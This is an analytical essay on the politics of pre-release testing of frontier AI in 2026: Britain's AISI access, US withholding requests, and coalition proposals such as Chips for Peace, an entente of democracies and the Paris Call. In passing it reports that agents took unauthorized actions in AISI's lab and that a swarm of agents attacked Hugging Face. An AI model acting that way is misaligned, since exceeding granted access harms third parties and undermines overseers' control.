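By August Britain seemed to have recovered its position. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Sandle of Reuters that AISI could test almost every frontier model from Western companies before release, and that only the United States had comparable access. That month AISI's testers caught AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic taking unauthorized actions in its laboratory.

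On September 1 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to AISI. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays the Financial Times' report that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Comparable American organizations did get it. Anthropic gave no public reason, though it said in its announcement that the model was available only to a set of US organizations and that it was working with the government to widen access. The British government replied that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

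A likely explanation came on September 24, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold AI models* (Stan, 2026) notes that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Neither official was named, and the companies declined to comment. Unlike the June order, the request appears to have had no legal force, but Anthropic seems to have complied.

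The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the administration had changed its mind. In the newspaper's account, summarized in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), AISI regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Narayan lobbied privately. The White House and the companies did not immediately comment, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

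The official British account is more guarded. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament on October 12 that ministers had been working with the developers and the US government to "retain access" to models before release. The talks ran from a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted in Scotland to the UN General Assembly in New York. Narayan named one model that AISI was then testing, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not mention Mythos 5.1 or any request from Washington to withhold anything.

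The table sets out what European testers could examine at each stage. ENISA is the EU's cybersecurity agency.

| Period in 2026 | AISI | EU bodies |
|---|---|---|
| **April to June 11** | Tested the Mythos preview, and Fable 5 before its launch | Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June |
| **June 12 to 30** | Needed an American licence for Mythos 5 and Fable 5; none reported | Lost the access they had been offered |
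| **July and August** | Almost every Western frontier model before release, according to the minister | ENISA still negotiating for Mythos; AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2 |
| **September 1 to 23** | GPT-6 Astra before release, but not Mythos 5.1 | ENISA began testing Mythos 5 on September 10, without Mythos 5.1 |
| **September 24 to October 10** | Reportedly had to wait for American reviews of new OpenAI and Anthropic models | No change reported |
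| **From October 11** | Early access reportedly restored; testing Gemini 4 Argon | No change reported |

It is unclear which of these models, if any, the EU's AI Office has tested itself. Developers are reluctant to give the office access to their models because it also regulates them, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defense research institute RUSI.

A long wait could leave allied testers well behind, because models' hacking ability is improving quickly. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that the best public models had gone in eighteen months from making almost no progress in a simulated attack on a company network to completing more than half of the steps, at a cost of about £65 per attempt (University of Surrey, *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK*, 2026). The next month, the Mythos preview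 completed all of AISI's own simulation.

### Why Washington did it

American officials said they made the September request to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). That reason is defensible, because a model that can find unknown flaws in common software threatens everyone who runs that software, and each extra team that has a version without safeguards adds some risk of a leak. If AISI still received the model before the public did, a short wait would do Britain little harm.

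The timing makes this explanation less convincing. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, identifies the models as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on September 22, two days before Politico's report. If foreign customers could buy them from that day, keeping them from British government testers protected very little. The senior official who defended the request to Politico also said that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". That seems inconsistent with the handling of Fable 5, whose safeguards AISI and the US government had both tested in the weeks before its launch.

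The official's other reason, "because they're American companies", concerns ownership rather than the safety of power grids. President Trump has said that "globalist" organizations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London policy organization, argued after the Mythos 5.1 report that US officials could see a British-led network of testers as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. On this view, the White House wanted to decide who judges American products. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes British fears that only the US government would review frontier AI.

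The administration has taken more control over who gets new models. Two unnamed people told CNBC that companies now needed government approval to join Anthropic's and OpenAI's early-access programs. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relays the report and adds that the White House calls participation voluntary.

But a government determined to be the only judge would probably not have given way so quickly. The reported request concerned when AISI could test, and officials are not known to have asked for a say in what it published. AISI's findings have no legal force, so they harm American companies much less than a European fine or a foreign grounding order would. Oatley and Nabors would expect Washington to press hardest against foreign rules that burden its companies, and AISI imposes no such rules.

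The administration improvised much of its policy in June. Ten days after announcing a voluntary scheme for early access, it issued a compulsory order, eased it for selected American organizations two weeks later and withdrew it four days after that. Chatham House calls the approach "volatile" and argues that cutting off foreign testers weakens the shared evidence governments would need in a crisis. The system that followed was not much clearer. Groups from the left and the right asked the administration to publish its AI security framework, and The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* found that companies were struggling to understand the trusted-partner program.

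Yet the improvised decisions all put Americans first. American organizations got Mythos 5 before allies did in June and Mythos 5.1 before AISI did in September, and American agencies were to review the next models before anyone abroad. Most likely, officials agreed on this priority but kept changing how they enforced it. The evidence for a plan to silence foreign testers is weaker, consisting mainly of Trump's remark, one anonymous quotation and the fears of British officials. It would become much stronger if Washington withheld a model from AISI after American reviewers had finished with it.

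### If AISI lost access for good

Britain has no certificate to withhold from an AI developer, whereas Canada was able to refuse to certify Gulfstream's jets until the United States threatened Canadian aircraft. In September, Washington did not have to threaten Britain or ask it to change a rule, because it could ask two American companies to stop cooperating with AISI. This would suppress a safety standard without changing any British law, since AISI cannot run its tests without a model.

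AISI could still examine models after release, as any customer can, and download open ones. It would lose access to versions without safeguards and to models that are never on general sale, such as Mythos 5.1. It would also lose the chance to warn a developer before launch. Tests after release still have some value. RUSI points out that developers' early tests often use harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, and that results depend heavily on the tools a tester gives the model.

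The obvious remedy is a law requiring testing. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said after the Mythos 5.1 report that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing mandatory. Narayan had told Reuters in August that Britain would consider regulation if voluntary testing stopped protecting the public. On October 12, Narayan (2026) went a little further in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, promising to "legislate wherever necessary". The changes ministers were then considering to a cybersecurity bill covered matters such as the reporting of near misses in essential services, but did not include a duty on developers to hand over models.

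A strict British law would not override an American export order. Parliament could forbid the sale of untested models in Britain, but if Washington refused to license their export, Britain could neither test the models nor use them. Two University of Surrey researchers, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, therefore recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access rather than rely on commercial contracts, which gave British users no protection in June. A guarantee would make another sudden cutoff more awkward for Washington but would not rule one out, since the United States suspended its technology agreement with Britain three months after signing it.

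Britain has something to offer in such a negotiation. AISI has more than 100 technical specialists, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, judges that it has more overall capacity than CAISI. AISI's testers find flaws that American companies can fix before criminals exploit them. This may help explain why the lobbying in September succeeded when the request for an exemption in June apparently failed, although the June request was for much more than access for testers.

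Woodward and Rogoyski also want Britain to run advanced models on its own territory so that a foreign government cannot switch them off. They consider a British rival to the American and Chinese developers unrealistic, though RUSI reports that a group of companies including BAE Systems plans to design a "fully sovereign" model. Open models are a partial fallback, but many of the best are Chinese, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that Washington has reportedly considered restricting Chinese models at home. If Washington asked allies to do the same, it would control their access to both American models and the Chinese alternatives.

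Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI take on work that does not depend on early access. It could set requirements for British firms that check AI systems in critical infrastructure, or lead research on how to verify developers' claims. This would also help AISI keep its specialists. European aviation regulators could examine the 737 MAX after the crashes because they still employed engineers. An institute that dismissed its testers whenever access stopped could not easily resume testing.

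The EU's AI Office would be in a stronger position against a request like the one in September, because it can demand information and access under published law, whereas the American early-access scheme depends on a classified threshold. A developer that wanted to cooperate with the office could tell the White House that European law required it to, and one that refused would risk a fine or losing European customers.

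Those powers would have helped much less against the June order. In 1982 European governments defeated Reagan's pipeline ban by ordering companies on their own territory to deliver, but Anthropic is an American company, and it obeyed Washington within about a day. The AI Office could have fined Anthropic for refusing access, but that would have punished the company for following American law. It could also have barred Anthropic's models, but the company had already switched them off. The office may also have no authority over a model that its developer offers only to American organizations. In September, more than a month after the AI Office gained its powers, ENISA was only beginning to test Mythos 5, and it still had no access to Mythos 5.1.

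## Coalitions that would make safety a condition of membership

The United States can cut a country off from advanced chips or AI models within hours, and it has used that power mainly to keep the technology from rivals. Several writers want a group of democracies to use this power to spread safety rules as well, so that a country would have to regulate dangerous AI to keep receiving the best technology. Any such plan would need a way to hold the United States to the same rules, since it would have the most power to punish other members and would be the hardest for them to punish.

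### Chips for Peace

The most complete plan is *Chips for Peace* (2024) by Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who once worked at OpenAI. The title refers to President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. *Chips for Peace* proposes that members regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and keep outsiders from undercutting them.

1. Members negotiate standards aimed only at catastrophic risks, and a central organization publishes them.
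2. Each government writes the standards into its own law. Developers test models for dangerous abilities before release. A model without such abilities falls outside the scheme, while a dangerous one needs safeguards or tighter restrictions.
3. Governments monitor the largest users of cloud computing to find out who may be training a frontier model.
4. The organization's experts carry out inspections and members review one another. The strongest members also use their intelligence services, law enforcement and diplomats.
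5. A government that does not comply risks expulsion, which would cut it off from advanced chips and models.

In return, poorer members could choose among cheaper access to models, help in adapting them, computing capacity, training and money. O'Keefe wants these countries to help design the offer, because China may provide technology with fewer conditions. But a government that received chips and model weights could leave the agreement and keep both. Renting computing power to that government would be safer, since the other members could stop the service.

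O'Keefe also wants procedures to check "the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states". Expulsion would be a weak threat against the United States, which is home to Nvidia and most of the leading AI developers. Its allies could retaliate, because Taiwan's TSMC makes 90% of advanced AI chips, by O'Keefe's estimate, and depends on Dutch machines. But they would have to act together, at great cost to their own companies, against a country that also protects most of them militarily.

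The Financial Action Task Force, one of O'Keefe's models, gave the United States its lowest grade on hidden company ownership but never put it on its lists of deficient countries. Nuclear inspections offer a somewhat better precedent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty exempted American plants from inspection, so West Germany and Japan complained that only their industries would bear the burden. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open civilian American plants to the IAEA. The agreement took effect in 1980, although the United States can exclude sites for national security reasons. Allies might win a similar concession on AI by arguing that their companies should not face tests that American competitors escape.

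O'Keefe admits that nobody knows whether governments can verify compliance at an acceptable cost. The plan also depends on members regulating in good faith, and he acknowledges that governments may regulate their own leading companies too leniently. Because Trump revoked Biden's order on safety test results, the United States would itself have to adopt much of what it asked of other members.

### Amodei's entente

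Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a different kind of bloc, an "entente" of democracies, in the October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei took the term from work at RAND, an American research organization. The democracies would secure the chip supply chain, develop AI quickly and slow their adversaries by denying them chips. They would use AI to gain military superiority, and they would share AI's benefits with countries that supported their strategy of promoting democracy. Amodei hoped that even rivals would eventually do better by accepting this offer than by competing.

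Amodei's entente made political support the condition for sharing in the benefits. He did not describe a common safety test, a body to write one, or a way for smaller members to make the United States keep its side of the bargain. The entente could improve safety indirectly, because a coalition that is well ahead can slow down without losing its lead.

Two years later, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it should, and gave two reasons for the change: AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face. He proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way.

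Companies in democratic countries would also agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of AI progress. Some of this would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, limited to what they could verify.

Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast companies could let AI improve itself, and control the pace of frontier development as a whole. Amodei still wants to keep export controls on China while the US and China negotiate over safety.

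These essays explain in more detail than the 2024 one how to check on companies, but they give allied governments little to do. Developers and American legislators would write most of the rules, and a country such as Australia would benefit without having a vote. An American law would still matter abroad. Once the United States had slowed its own companies, Oatley and Nabors would expect it to press other countries to slow theirs. The law would therefore give the United States a commercial motive it now lacks to export a safety standard.

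Others object to the person making the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead has an interest in limits that preserve its lead. This is a good reason not to let companies set the limits among themselves, but a weaker argument against the law Amodei proposes, which a legislature could rewrite.

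### Whether a lead buys safety

Soon after Amodei proposed the entente, the physicist Max Tegmark called the strategy "fundamentally flawed and against US national security interests" in *The AGI Entente Delusion*. Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The entente strategy assumes that whoever builds AGI first will control it, but Tegmark thinks developers are closer to building it than to learning how to control it. If he is right, a race would make everyone, including the winner, lose control sooner.

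Tegmark proposes that the United States and China each ban, for their own protection, AI systems that their developers cannot control. Both could still build narrower AI tools, and would later press other countries to adopt similar rules. The plan resembles the Soviet-American cooperation on nuclear weapons that Coe and Vaynman describe. Neither power would have to trust the other's goodwill, but each would want proof that the other was not secretly building a banned system.

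The main disagreement is over whether more time would solve the control problem. Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, because today's models are advanced enough for researchers to study what goes wrong. He also argues that if democracies simply stopped developing the technology, authoritarian states would build it first. In a paper on two possible futures for 2028, Anthropic credits American export controls with preserving the democracies' lead in computing power.

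Suppose American companies are twelve months ahead of Chinese ones but only two months ahead of each other, and making a new model safe takes six extra months. If all the American companies delay, the coalition will still be six months ahead of China. A company that delays alone will fall four months behind its nearest American competitor, so it probably won't delay. The lead over China therefore leaves time for safety only if something restrains competition among American companies. The 2026 essays provide such a restraint, which the 2024 entente lacked. If making the model safe takes eighteen months, the lead is too short, and the coalition needs an agreement with China.

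Tegmark's objection is therefore strong against the original entente and weaker against the later version. It would become strong again if governments kept the export controls but never adopted the limits at home. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but asks why anyone assumes Americans would still control an AI powerful enough to give them dominance. Amodei acknowledges that danger and praises the White House for taking steps toward an incident hotline with China. The hotline could help contain an accident but would not limit what either country builds.

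Another criticism is that any coalition of democracies is too small. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* calls for a UN process on verification and for giving the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks a central role in setting standards. It also calls for a body outside any single coalition that could certify or restrict the most dangerous systems. Such a body would have more legitimacy than an American-led club, but it would need the consent of both China and the United States, which has rejected global governance of AI.

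### Sharing ownership with the leader

Governments could build the most advanced AI together instead of regulating many developers. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the British research group Forethought recommends learning from the consortium that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. Forethought considers Intelsat a better comparison than the Manhattan Project or the physics laboratory CERN, because customers will probably use AGI mostly for commercial purposes.

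Eleven countries founded Intelsat in August 1964, when the United States was the only Western country able to launch communications satellites. Members shared the costs and revenue and gained access to the network. Intelsat also set technical standards for ground stations, which members accepted because a station was useless unless it passed the tests required to connect.

Comsat, the American company that managed the system, began with 61% of the votes, and its share could not fall below 50.6% as more countries joined. It could always block a decision, but it could not decide important matters alone, because approval required at least 12.5 percentage points more of the vote than Comsat held. At its minimum share, Comsat needed the support of members holding about a quarter of the remaining votes.

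The founders had agreed to renegotiate these terms within a few years. The permanent agreement, in force from 1973, capped any member's vote at 40%, and Comsat later stopped managing Intelsat. The United States thus accepted less power than it had at first, but it kept its control over rockets. When France and West Germany needed an American launch for their Symphonie satellite, Washington insisted that they not use the satellite to compete with Intelsat. This encouraged Europe to develop its own rocket, Ariane.

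Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a project founded by a small group of democracies. Votes would be tied to ownership shares, with 52% for the United States. Members would forbid the training of frontier models outside the project, so it would in effect set the safety standard for everyone. They would share control over its computers and model weights. The main aims are to give the project a monopoly on developing AGI and to limit the leading country's ability to slide into dictatorship.

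With 52% of the votes, the United States could decide alone any question that needs only a simple majority. Under Intelsat's old rule, it would also need about a quarter of the other members' votes. The more of the important decisions the founders put under such a rule, the better they protect themselves, but the less reason Washington has to join. It might still accept to share the enormous costs and secure its allies' chipmaking. But Intelsat sold telephone and television links, and sharing those threatened American power far less than sharing AGI would.

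Wider ownership also creates more chances for theft. A commenter on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought it would be hard, perhaps impossible, to stop the technology from spreading beyond a multinational project, and that this alone could make the project undesirable. Members could encrypt the weights and split the key so that no government could unlock them alone. This would protect stored copies, but a model has to be decrypted to run, so the country hosting the data center could still seize the decrypted weights.

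### If the leader gets far ahead

All three plans depend on the United States continuing to need its partners. Suppose it values their markets and chipmaking machines at 5 and gives up 3 by obeying the common standard and sharing the benefits, so it gains by staying. If AI later helps American companies make their own machines, and this reduces the value of the partners' contribution to 2, the United States would do better to leave. By then the partners may have too little left to bargain with.

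The partners would therefore need early concessions that the United States could not easily take back. Data centers on allied territory would help because Washington could not run them without the host's consent, although it could still refuse to supply new chips or models. An American law enforced by American courts might restrain a president more than a promise to allies would. Embedded evaluators could warn the partners that the United States was about to pull away, if Washington let them report abroad.

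None of these measures would stop a determined government from breaking its promises once it had become far stronger than its allies. They could make a broken promise more visible, and more damaging to that government while its allies' cooperation still mattered.

### What allies have tried

Allied governments have meanwhile started with promises that do not require the United States to bind itself. At Evian in June 2026, the United States joined the other G7 members in promising "sharing of data, impartial evaluations and common standards in assessments methodologies" (quoted in Bitter, 2026, *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*). The leaders also asked the G7's cyber expert group to improve the exchange of information, where appropriate.

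At Evian the leaders agreed that they needed common methods, much as the network of AI safety institutes had, but did not settle which results should stop a release. Bitter reports that the other members were meanwhile spending heavily to depend less on American technology. For most of them, the "trusted partners" talks on access to American models were more urgent.

British prime minister Andy Burnham, who succeeded Keir Starmer, promised at the UN to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to pursue common safety standards, Butcher reported in October. On October 12 Narayan, the AI minister, argued that developers could not be left to regulate themselves. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported in November that Britain still intended to take international standards to the G20.

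The G20 includes both the United States and China, so an agreement there could cover nearly all frontier developers. But the G20 works by consensus, and President Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves, so Drezner's theory would predict a text vague enough for every government to sign. Britain would have a stronger case if it first passed the AI law it has postponed since 2024.

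### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron of France obtained more specific promises on November 9, 2026, at a meeting of about 50 people, many of them on video. Six countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) adds that the call remained open to others. By the next day, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omitted the Japanese company Sakana AI, one of the original ten.

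The signatories promised to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework is meant to cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, which is absent from Pax Silica's joint texts. The signatories will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and set up a public collection of test materials. They also want to classify incidents the same way and warn one another quickly. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, and developers promised to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training.

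Much of this would help allied testers, but the wording leaves developers considerable discretion. They promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". If the White House again asked a company to keep a model from AISI, the company could probably agree without breaking this promise. The signatories also commit to comply strictly with standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". This commitment has some force in France, where EU law applies, but much less in a country that has not set any standards.

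The Paris Call sets no deadlines, penalties or shared limits on risk. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thought it lacked enforcement power. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, took part, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Élysée's copy, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), includes verification among the areas where the participants want immediate results, but the copy from Canada, which also signed, leaves it out.

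A few weeks later, Google did join a looser set of promises, the ten Dumfries House Principles. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the others that accepted them. The principles grew out of the King's meeting with developers in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with British-American relations, drafted them. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reported on December 4 that the companies had committed to "a human-centred approach". The principles are pledges rather than law, so a British regulator could not fine a company for ignoring them.

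### Setting rules without a frontier developer

A country can regulate the sale of a product it does not make. A developer will meet a foreign standard if the customers it would otherwise lose are worth more than the cost of complying. The six countries that first signed the Paris Call produce roughly 7% of the world's economic output. Adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone raises the share to about 14%, a little more than half that of the United States. Together the nine would be a market that few developers could ignore, but the Paris Call does not commit them to close it to anyone.

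The European Union has shown that a large market can make rules for companies based elsewhere. Most leading American developers accepted the safety chapter of its code of practice, partly because EU law backed it. *The Week in AI Governance* judged that even Anthropic would have to improve some of its practices as a result.

Allies can also keep a standard easy to meet by requiring things developers already do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American state laws and foreign laws increasingly share the same elements: a written safety framework, some publication of that framework, an assessment of dangerous abilities, and measures to reduce the risks. Nearly all of them also require security measures. If Canada asked for a framework that California already requires, OpenAI would have little reason to resist, and Washington would have a weaker case for calling the rule a trade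 barrier. A requirement to delay a release would be much harder to impose, because the developer could launch everywhere else first.

Allies would still need people able to judge what a developer gave them, and most have few. Britain has the strongest testing team among them. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, so Parliament could also regulate some frontier research directly, though Google could respond by moving the work. No ally can make an American company hand over a model that the US government forbids it to export.

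The Netherlands and Japan have another source of influence, because chip factories need their machines. They could in principle refuse to sell those machines to countries that did not test dangerous models, which is close to what O'Keefe proposed. So far they have restricted sales largely in step with American export controls, and the Paris Call does not mention using chipmaking equipment to enforce safety. If they refused to sell to the United States, they would risk their toolmakers' access to American parts and technology.
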